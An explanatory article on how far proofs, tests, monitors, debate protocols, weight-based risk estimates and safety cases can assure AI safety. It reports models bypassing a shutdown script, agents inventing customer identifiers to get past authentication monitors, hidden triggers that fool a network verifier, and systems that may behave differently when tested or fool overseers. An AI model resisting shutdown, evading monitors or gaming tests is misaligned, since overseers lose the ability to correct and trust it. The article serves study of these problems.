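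*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, lists what those parts relied on without proof: the operating system that sends the messages, the verification tools, and the specification. A specification can leave out a necessary requirement. For example, a client that gets no reply may resend its request, and if the specification doesn't require a request to take effect at most once, a verified server could charge a customer twice. We can't tell from the 16 bugs whether the three systems were more reliable than unverified ones, because the study didn't compare them.

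Hardware can also depart from its model. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited internal shortcuts in processors. The official description of the instruction set omits these shortcuts, so a proof based on that description can't rule out the attacks.

### Rounding errors in verified neural networks

Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact answer needs one more binary digit than the format can store. So (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) gives 1. The two expressions are equal in a proof about real numbers.

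Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They used trained image classifiers and a verifier that should have given exact answers. For some images, the verifier certified that no change within the permitted size could alter the label, but they found one that did. They looked for images that the verifier would only just accept, because a tiny error could make its answer wrong. By contrast, the score in the small "cat" network used earlier to explain bound propagation provably stays above 0.5, so an error of a millionth couldn't change the answer.

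An attacker who designs the network can do more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks whose real robustness differed radically from what the verifier calculated. They could also add to any network a hidden trigger that the verifier missed completely. Very small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected others were possible.

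A verifier can allow for the worst possible rounding error and certify a slightly smaller region. The proof then holds despite rounding if the allowance covers the arithmetic of both the verifier and the network, including the order in which the deployed hardware adds numbers.

### Do the power-seeking theorems apply to trained AI?

In those cases a model left out a detail of the machine, but people can also apply a correct theorem to a system it doesn't cover. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Many readers took this as a proof that advanced AI will seek power.

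In a small example of the argument, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three other final states. It maximises its long-run average reward, so its best choice is whichever leads to the final state with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutting down is optimal in 6 of them, and staying on is optimal in the other three quarters.

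The general theorem replaces this count with a symmetry condition. Roughly, the outcomes available after one action must include a relabelled copy of all the outcomes available after the other. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent observes the state fully, reward depends only on the state, and the policy is optimal. The version about final states further requires that the agent maximise long-run average reward.

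"Most" in this theorem refers to the ways of reassigning rewards to states. The theorem does not give the probability that a developer will choose one of those assignments. A developer who wants the agent to shut down can give the shutdown state the highest reward, and the optimal agent will then shut down.

Turner himself later objected to applying the result to trained networks. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the finished network need not be optimising for reward. If it isn't, a theorem about policies that maximise reward doesn't describe it.

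He and Prasad Tadepalli had meanwhile tried to drop the assumption of optimality. Their *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) covers any decision procedure that can be redirected flexibly enough toward different outcomes by changing its settings, including some learning methods. But this theorem is also a claim about most settings, and training might produce unusual ones.

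So neither theorem gives the probability that a particular language model will resist shutdown, though both are reasons to check. Turner's objection doesn't show that trained networks are safe either. The experiments in which some models bypassed a shutdown script are more direct evidence about trained systems.

### What a clean test record proves

Testing examines the running system itself, so it can reveal errors that the model left out. But it also rests on assumptions, such as that the trials are independent and that each fails with the same probability p. Under these assumptions, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

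After 10,000 clean trials the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show it. To support a limit of one failure in a million uses, testers need about 3 million clean trials. For one failure in a billion hours, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

Tests have to be independent of each other, so 10,000 rewordings of one question don't count as 10,000 trials. They also have to resemble real use, which will be very different from the tests if an attacker is searching for failures. The problem is worse if the system can tell when it is being tested, because it may then behave differently in real use.

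Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, explains why experience with other machines misleads people about software. A good driver can try a car on a few roads and predict how it will handle a steep hill. Software is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A clean test record also may not carry over to a program that differs by one line, which is the complaint De Millo and colleagues made about verification.

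Smith pointed out that simulated tests have a further weakness, because the people who build the simulator also rely on a model of the world. If they forget to include the moon, it will be missing from every simulated night.

### Which errors each kind of evidence catches

| Error | Proof | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| The program breaks its specification on a rare input | Rules it out, if the proof and its assumptions are right | Usually misses it |
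| The specification omits something people want, as in 14 = 1 × 14 | Misses it, though writing the proof may expose it | Finds it if someone recognises a bad result |
| The compiler, hardware or arithmetic differs from the model | Misses it | Finds it if the tests use the real parts and trigger the difference |
| The world contains something nobody thought of | Misses it | Finds it only if it turns up during a trial in real conditions |

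A proof also helps testers decide where to look, because errors can remain wherever it makes an assumption. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that his team still tests seL4 code that the proof assumes is correct and versions of the kernel that it doesn't cover. They also test verified code to check that it runs fast enough and that its interface does what they intended, and they test the kernel together with the libraries people use. For a certified image classifier, a comparable test would run the network on the hardware it will use and concentrate on images that the verifier only just accepts, since Jia and Rinard found the failures there.

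## Could a whole AI system come with a safety guarantee?

A proof about a program can't cover what its designers left out of their model of the world, as the moon over Greenland showed. Some researchers still want proofs about the effects of whole AI systems, including ones more capable than people. They would write down their model of the world so that others could inspect and challenge it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several such approaches under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. Its 17 authors include Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

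The paper argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. The paper's model of progress is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. However, bridge builders already knew they wanted a bridge that stays up, and it is much harder to say what a general-purpose AI should never do.

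### A model, a specification and a verifier

Besides the AI itself, a guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. The specification requires the AI to reject sequences that people could use to produce pathogens or toxins. For each sequence, the system has to verify that the risk stays below a cautious limit. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check its output instead of its reasoning.

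In the formal definition, a world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each policy π a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permissible range. For the DNA machine, the score could be the probability of going a year without making a dangerous sequence, and the permissible range could be 0.9999 to 1.

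The formula doesn't fix the range. If it ran from 0 to 1, every system would qualify and the guarantee would be vacuous. The paper's informal definition therefore also requires the specification to express limits on risk that society has set, ideally through collective deliberation. It requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible.

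Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully checked | A specification that holds in every possible world, so that no model is needed |
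| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Handwritten rules for limited properties | A complete statement of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proved limit on the probability of failure, short enough for people to check |

A system can mix levels, for instance by modelling its sensors strictly and its users loosely. Some modest properties reach the top level for world models, even though that level sounds impossible. For example, proving "Never make a sequence on this list" doesn't require a model of disease, because the property concerns only the machine's output.

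The definition allows weaker verifiers than the word "guaranteed" suggests. It accepts an asymptotic guarantee, such as one from a testing program that would cover every input if it ran forever. The paper says elsewhere that strong guarantees need one of the top three levels, where the verifier can at least measure how much is left to check after a finite time.

### Bounding harm when the model is uncertain

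Nobody can write a whole world model by hand for a complicated environment. Bengio proposes learning many possible models, or theories, from data and weighting each by its probability given the evidence. Calculating these weights exactly is usually infeasible, so he would train a large neural network to sample theories with roughly the right probabilities. More training should bring these probabilities closer to the correct ones.

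A verifier could then use the theories to limit the probability of harm, but it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose that three theories remain for a particular DNA sequence:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 0.5% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is about 0.6%, so a verifier that applied a 1% limit to the average would accept the sequence. If the limit had to hold under every theory, theory C would make the verifier reject it. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses an approach between these two, ignoring the least likely theories. Here, a verifier that ignored theories with a weight below 5% would accept the sequence, because it would drop C, the only theory that predicts serious trouble.

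None of these figures bounds the true risk if all three theories are wrong, which is the realizability problem again. Any finite amount of training may also leave errors in the network's weights, so a sound bound has to allow for them.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The most basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Even with a perfect theory of physics, we couldn't tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the detailed state of human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable.

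Proponents of such guarantees reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The formula doesn't provide a value for ε. If ε is one in 10,000, the lower bound is 99% after 100 steps but only 37% after 10,000, which a system taking one step a minute would reach in about a week.

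For long periods, they propose approving the system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Meanwhile, a monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong and hands control to a simpler backup system if it finds any. The backup has to suit the task, since switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe.

For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do without saying how likely each action is. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whatever the person does. Kosoy's sets of distributions work in a similar way, and the drawback is again excessive caution. For example, a car that allows for any pedestrian suddenly running into the road has to drive very slowly past every pavement.

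They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good answer to people who fear such an AI but think the world is unpredictable. However, an attacker only needs to predict how one plan will turn out, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful result. The AI's knowledge may also be in a network that nobody can interpret, so people couldn't check it or use it in a proof.

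Their broadest reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Regulators can then dispute them, and companies or countries that distrust one another can check the same proof, much as parties to nuclear treaties check each other's activities. This is a strong argument for writing assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions will be accurate enough for a high-assurance guarantee.

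Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, agrees that existing methods for building provably correct policies are impractical in open-ended settings, because they need an explicit, finite model and may have to explore all its states. He proposes that agents learn a model and verify it at the same time. In his example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut through a warehouse, and its model predicts that the route is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there. A verifier that tracks where the model has enough data would mark the shortcut as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It leaves open, among other problems, how to measure how far a learned model can be trusted.

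### Can anyone specify harm?

"Don't cause harm" is an obvious candidate for a specification. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on cause and effect. Each possible outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, which represents what would be normal there. An action causes harm if

1. the actual outcome is worse than the default, and
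2. some other action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an AI prescribes drug A and the patient recovers but is left with a rash, an outcome worth 0.6. Drug B would have led to a full recovery, worth 1. The AI caused harm if the default is 0.9, but it caused none if the default is 0.5 because most patients with this illness do worse. If drug B would have caused the same rash, choosing A over B did no harm, whatever the default.

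The definition specifies what information is needed to judge harm, but someone still has to supply it. People may disagree about the utilities and the default, and the world model has to predict what the other drug would have done. The paper calls the definition only a starting point and says that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Its example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, think some harms can't be specified formally at all, such as graphic images, whose meaning depends on the culture.

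Formal rules can still help with conflicts between values. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) wrote a short program that ranks actions by the ethical rules they break. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth would endanger a life, which breaks a rule with priority 100, while lying breaks a rule with priority 50. The program therefore selects lying, without needing a special exception for attackers. But it relies on a yes-or-no input for whether the truth would endanger a life, and Drechsler and Plump point out that a formally correct decision may still be wrong if that input misdescribes the situation.

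Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, so they face the same difficulty. They add that AI could help by suggesting specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates conflict. They also argue that a whole system can be easier to specify than one of its parts. For instance, "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to state than what it means for a camera to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

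The last answer is the most useful, though it requires more of the world model, which has to represent how the camera's mistakes lead to collisions. The first answer is weaker because a guarantee doesn't cover anything the specification omits, whereas a method meant only to reduce the number of failures can work with a rough specification.

### Can anyone find the proofs?

Even with a good model and specification, someone has to prove that the system meets the specification. Such proofs take highly specialised work even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a verifier that rejects some safe systems, so the practical question is how many useful ones it would reject.

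Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of the proving. They would train a system on mathematics and computer science alone and let it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it had little knowledge of the outside world and no way to act on it. People wouldn't need to trust this system or understand its proofs, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proofs. Once a field has good specifications and methods, verifying each new system should take much less effort than verifying the first.

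Recent results support part of this answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on language models. In one of the studies, a tool called DafnyPro found correct proofs for 86% of a set of programming problems, 16 percentage points more than the previous best.

Proofs about what an agent will do are at an earlier stage. The review found that model checkers, which search all the states a system can reach, had handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, but a long programming task may take hundreds. If several agents work together, the number of combined states grows quickly, and some questions about what a group of agents can achieve become undecidable when the agents can't see one another's information.

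The prospects for a proof therefore depend heavily on the task. When an AI translates a program from C into Rust, another programming language, the original program supplies most of the specification. The verifier must show that the two versions behave alike and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model can be little more than a description of the permitted inputs and of what an attacker can do. The paper also gives the example of an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. The verifier would then need a trustworthy model of the climate and the ecosystems, which a better theorem prover can't provide.

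### Where the work stands

In April 2025, more than 100 people from universities, AI companies and governments met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area. It also says current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable AI models. Russell, Bengio and Max Tegmark helped to plan the document and had co-written the 2024 proposal, so this assessment comes partly from supporters of the approach.

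Song and colleagues describe more limited forms of the idea. One is to turn part of what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify that code. This works only for skills that can be written down. A physicist can program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the way she recognises her mother. Another is to guarantee only some parts of a system, so that people have less to control.

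The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, has backed research on the approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple worked there when the 2024 paper appeared. The paper recommends a mix of approaches, including ordinary testing. It predicts early successes from narrow guarantees, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesis machine can't make certain pathogens.

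### One rule for a customer-service agent

Most formal work on language-model agents also concerns narrow rules. These agents use a language model to choose actions, such as looking up an order or sending a refund. Barke and Murali suggest describing an agent's run as a *trace*, a list of events in the order they happened, and stating rules about traces.

One rule on their list is that an agent may retrieve an order only after authenticating the customer it belongs to. They classify it as a job for *linear temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For every customer c, the rule could be written as

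¬retrieve(c) W authenticate(c).

The symbol ¬ means "not". "A W B" means that A holds at every step until B happens, and that A holds throughout if B never happens. So the agent can't retrieve c's order until it has authenticated c, but it doesn't have to do either. The rule sorts traces like this:

| Trace | Verdict |
|---|---|
| authenticate(Ana), retrieve(Ana) | Permitted |
| retrieve(Ana), authenticate(Ana) | Forbidden, because authentication came too late |
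| authenticate(Ben), retrieve(Ana) | Forbidden, because the agent authenticated the wrong customer |
| authenticate(Ana), retrieve(Ana), send Ana's address to Ben | Permitted, but harmful |

This rule is easy to enforce. A monitor only has to record which customers the agent has authenticated, and it can block a forbidden retrieval before it happens. It does not need information about the language model or a prediction of what the agent will do next.

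The last trace passes because the rule doesn't cover sending addresses. In a similar example from Barke and Murali, an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a reply without breaking a rule about when to reply. They suggest forbidding every action that isn't explicitly allowed. That would stop the password leak if leaking were a separate action. But a shop's agent has to send messages, so the shop would also need a rule about what they may contain and who may receive them.

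Whether a system obeys a rule can also depend on how its events are logged. Suppose one agent reserves a file and lets a helper agent work on it, under a rule that the file must be released before anyone reserves it again. One log might record the first agent's release before the helper starts, and another might record it after the helper finishes. The same run can then obey the rule in one log and break it in the other, so designers have to specify how events are logged as carefully as they specify the rule.

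### Translations that look right

Few people who write company policies know temporal logic, so researchers ask language models to translate the policies into it. A well-formed translation can still have the wrong meaning. For the rule about orders, a model might write "always, if the agent retrieves Ana's order, it eventually authenticates Ana". This formula uses the right events, but it forbids the first trace in the table and permits the second.

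Dantas and colleagues regard translation as the main bottleneck. On a benchmark for describing planning problems in a formal language, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote 96.1% of the descriptions in valid form, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. For temporal logic, one tool got between 44% and 86% of its translations right, depending on how it resolved ambiguities.

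Newer models may do much better, so these percentages are a poor guide to what is possible now. But even if errors are now rarer, a verifier given the wrong formula can correctly report that an unsafe plan satisfies it, and users may then trust the plan more than they would have without the verifier.

### Blocking an action doesn't finish the task

The review found that *runtime monitoring*, which checks each action just before or while the agent takes it, was the most mature method. One system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and each rule took milliseconds to check. A check before the agent starts can cover every path through a workflow. One such tool did this in under a second for workflows with up to 5,000 steps, but the workflow has to be set in advance, and most agents plan as they go. A monitor can handle these agents, but it guarantees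 only the next action or the next few.

Preventing bad actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task well. In one study of agents that handle customers' transactions, a monitor blocked most unsafe actions, yet the agents still completed few tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents tried others, and some invented customer identifiers to get past authentication.

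This needn't happen with every monitor. A system called Agent-C makes the language model produce a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised the share of behaviour that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the usefulness score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The study with the poor results used two much smaller models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the monitor.

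All this evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. One person chose the studies for the review. Three co-authors later checked it and found ten eligible papers that the search had missed. They also judged three of the included papers to be outside the review's scope, because those papers translate English into logic but don't involve agents.

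### What gets checked, and what gets left out

Temporal logic is the most common formal basis in the review, used in 13 of the 38 studies. It suits rules about the order of actions, which are what researchers mostly check. Only one study is based on probabilities, although language models behave randomly. Barke and Murali deliberately stay close to familiar software faults, such as broken permissions and leaked secrets, and set aside most of the social harms that other researchers worry about.

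The goal for the DNA machine narrows in the same way. A company can prove that the machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list, which would be useful. But the original aim was to stop people from making anything dangerous, and a new pathogen wouldn't be on the list. If researchers count only proved properties as progress, they will tend to work on better lists and faster checks rather than the biology needed to find out what the list lacks.

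Some gaps result more from habit than from difficulty. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems that verify or enforce rules for agents. Five fully cover the order of actions, but none fully checks whether the identifiers an agent supplies are genuine, even though invented identifiers were a main cause of failure in the customer-transaction study. They suggest comparing each identifier with a trusted record. A monitor could do this about as easily as it checks the order of events, but only if the specification includes it.

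## What can stand in for a proof when none is available?

Nobody knows how to prove that an AI's long research report is honest. A monitor can't check this either, although it can check that a customer-service agent authenticated a customer before opening her order. Some researchers therefore look for something weaker than a proof that still gives more assurance than a good test score. They train AI systems in a game that honest players should win, estimate from a network's weights how often it will fail, or combine proofs, tests and safeguards in one written argument that others can challenge.

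### Two debaters and a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue with each other. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which gave more true and useful information, and one side wins what the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can settle whether this holds in any particular setting.

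Their theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Without a debate, this judge can check answers to problems in the class NP if someone supplies the right evidence. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially many steps.

One example is a debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are only 6. To defend her total, she has to give a count for each half, say 4 from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then splits that range, and after four splits in total she has to defend a claim about a single number, for example that 15 is prime. The judge checks only that claim. For a range of 2^100 numbers, the debate needs 100 splits.

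But Bob has to know how many primes each range contains. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^50 steps for the larger range. The theorem allows this because it doesn't limit the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Arguments with a mistake nobody can find

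A debater with limited computing power can lose even when he knows that his opponent is lying. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), using an example from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. Let x be the product of two enormous primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal a factor. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob would have to find a range that does, which would mean factoring x. A widely used encryption system relies on this being too hard. Alice's case is an *obfuscated argument*, one that both debaters know contains a mistake that neither can find. Such arguments also arose in practice, in Barnes's experiments.

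*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring a debater to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The opponent picks a step to dispute, and the human judges only that step. The paper proves that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. If an AI drafted a contract, for example, a lawyer would read only a few sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. But many useful answers don't come with a complete argument of this kind. For a large change to a program, the AI would have to explain how every piece of the code works and answer every objection in advance.

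The 2025 protocol doesn't require the full argument. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains points in proportion to his error and he loses the same number. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges whatever remains in the last round.

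Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can reject the conclusion and still give every subclaim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says 90% is too high. Alice therefore gains nothing on average by lying, even though Bob never finds the mistake.

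### What the debate theorem assumes

This protocol can hurt honest provers, because Bob can also spread doubt over the subclaims of a true argument. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest Alice a reward only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where the designers choose ρ.

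Suppose a review covers 60 drug trials, 40 of which favour the drug. Overturning ten of the 40 removes the majority, so ρ = 4. If each favourable trial has a 5% chance of being wrong, the risk that the conclusion changes is at most 20%. If each has a 25% chance, that risk could reach 100%. A proof with ten steps, all of them necessary, has ρ = 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step could put its conclusion at a risk of 50%.

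Designers can choose a larger ρ to admit more fragile arguments, but this weakens the incentive to be honest. Over d + 1 levels of argument, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and six levels, that is 1/4,096. Distinguishing such a small reward from zero requires a more precise estimator.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, some estimator can keep the reward for wrong answers close to zero without using much more computation than the prover. "Much more" has a technical meaning here, since their bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so an argument has to split into only a few subclaims at a time.

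Both results concern the best strategies in the game, so the theorem applies only if training finds something close to them. Alice also has to know the answer to every subclaim that might come up. If both conditions hold, she gives the correct answer with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a small error the designers allow. They suggest using Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked. But a lying prover can also earn a high reward from a badly trained estimator, so the check is reliable only if the estimator is well trained.

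The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error. The 2023 team had formalised one of its main theorems in Lean, a proof assistant, which makes that kind of mistake much less likely.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* to other safety researchers, Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She had wanted a way to tell them apart from honest arguments that are long and fragile, but this protocol rejects both. Its designers accept that it will reject some true answers, since accepting a lie would be more dangerous.

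Irving added in the discussion that the debaters have to be similar. A much stronger prover could hide flaws that the estimator would never suspect, so the estimator has to know what the prover knows. One reader asked what would happen if human judges always found cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Irving agreed that a systematic bias could defeat the scheme and called it a big issue. The theorem doesn't address such bias because it assumes that the human's judgement is correct.

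### What the experiments measured

The 2018 paper reports one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

These are large improvements, but the experiment leaves out most of what makes debate hard. The judge was a program, so the results provide no evidence about human biases. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed. They also didn't break a claim into subclaims, so obfuscated arguments couldn't arise.

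In most later experiments, language models have acted as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" from these experiments that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. Higher accuracy supports the general idea, but doesn't test the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. To test those, researchers would have to measure how stable the debaters' arguments are and whether an estimator can keep up with a prover that tries to obfuscate. Irving thought the follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended using well-trained human judges and checking whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability. Many experiments test only whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin, which a method can do while still failing often.

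### Estimates from the weights

Debate assesses what a system says, whereas the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to work out what a network will do from its weights and training history. One ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, describes the plan as estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic, then training the model until the estimate is low enough. Such an estimate could pick up the risk of a failure that happens once in a billion uses, even though ordinary testing will probably miss it and a proof that it never happens may be impossible to find.

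He illustrates such an estimate with a question about whole numbers. A smaller version is easy to check: how many numbers from 1 to 1,000 have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats? For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, and 1 has none, which counts as even.

Even and odd seem equally common, and knowing the answer for one number doesn't appear to help with the next, so a first guess is 500. We then check the numbers from 1 to 8. Three of them (1, 4 and 6) have an even number of factors. For the other 992 we keep the original guess of one half, which gives

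3 + 992/2 = 499.

The true count is 493. If we had assumed that the unchecked numbers resemble the first eight, we would have guessed 375. Choosing the eight at random wouldn't help much, because the guess would typically be off by about 180.

ARC calls the first method *mechanistic* because it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This matters for an AI that might behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. But a mechanistic estimate can also be badly wrong. Nobody has proved that the answers for different numbers are as independent as this estimate assumes. ARC hopes that whenever such an assumption fails, someone can find the reason and add it to the estimate.

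The same method works on a very small network. Let its output be max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. From this we can calculate the average output without running the network:

5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995.

Bringing the typical error down to 0.01 by sampling would require running the network on about 85,000 random inputs. In a deeper network, the values inside no longer follow exact bell curves, so ARC's method tracks more numbers that describe the shape of their distribution, called cumulants. It calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's.

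### The matching sampling principle

ARC's target is the *matching sampling principle* that, for any network architecture and any degree of precision, there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks of that architecture with randomly drawn weights. The estimator may still do worse than sampling on some individual networks.

So far ARC has an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, networks made of fully connected layers. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, it estimates a network's average output with less computation than sampling needs for the same average accuracy. The researcher calls this one of the "crown jewels" of the approach. He regards transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as work still to do.

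One weakness of the principle as a target is that it depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not clearly defined. Without that word, sampling would trivially satisfy the principle. The researcher gives examples of what an estimator must not assume, which are enough to guide work on particular networks but not to state a theorem about all of them.

Trained networks are also far from random, because training builds structure into the weights. A dangerous tendency would be part of that structure. ARC wants to describe the structure and give that description to the estimator as advice, but according to the researcher, it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this. He writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

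Reading the structure from finished weights may be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could be true of a network. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training. It also has to handle real users' questions, which don't follow a bell curve. The researcher accepts ordinary sampling for these, reasoning that training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers but hasn't shaped the questions. Someone also has to define "catastrophic", which ARC has recently spent very little time on.

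Even if everything worked, the result would be an estimate of the risk, not an upper limit on it. Training a model to lower the estimate would also favour models whose failures the estimator misses, which is Goodhart's law again. The plan requires an estimator that stays accurate under this training, and nobody has built one.

### Safety cases

Neither a debate theorem nor an estimate would be enough to justify using a powerful system. A *safety case* is an attempt to put all the evidence into one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for the most capable AI models and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable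 risk. Someone has to decide which risks are acceptable before anyone can judge the argument.

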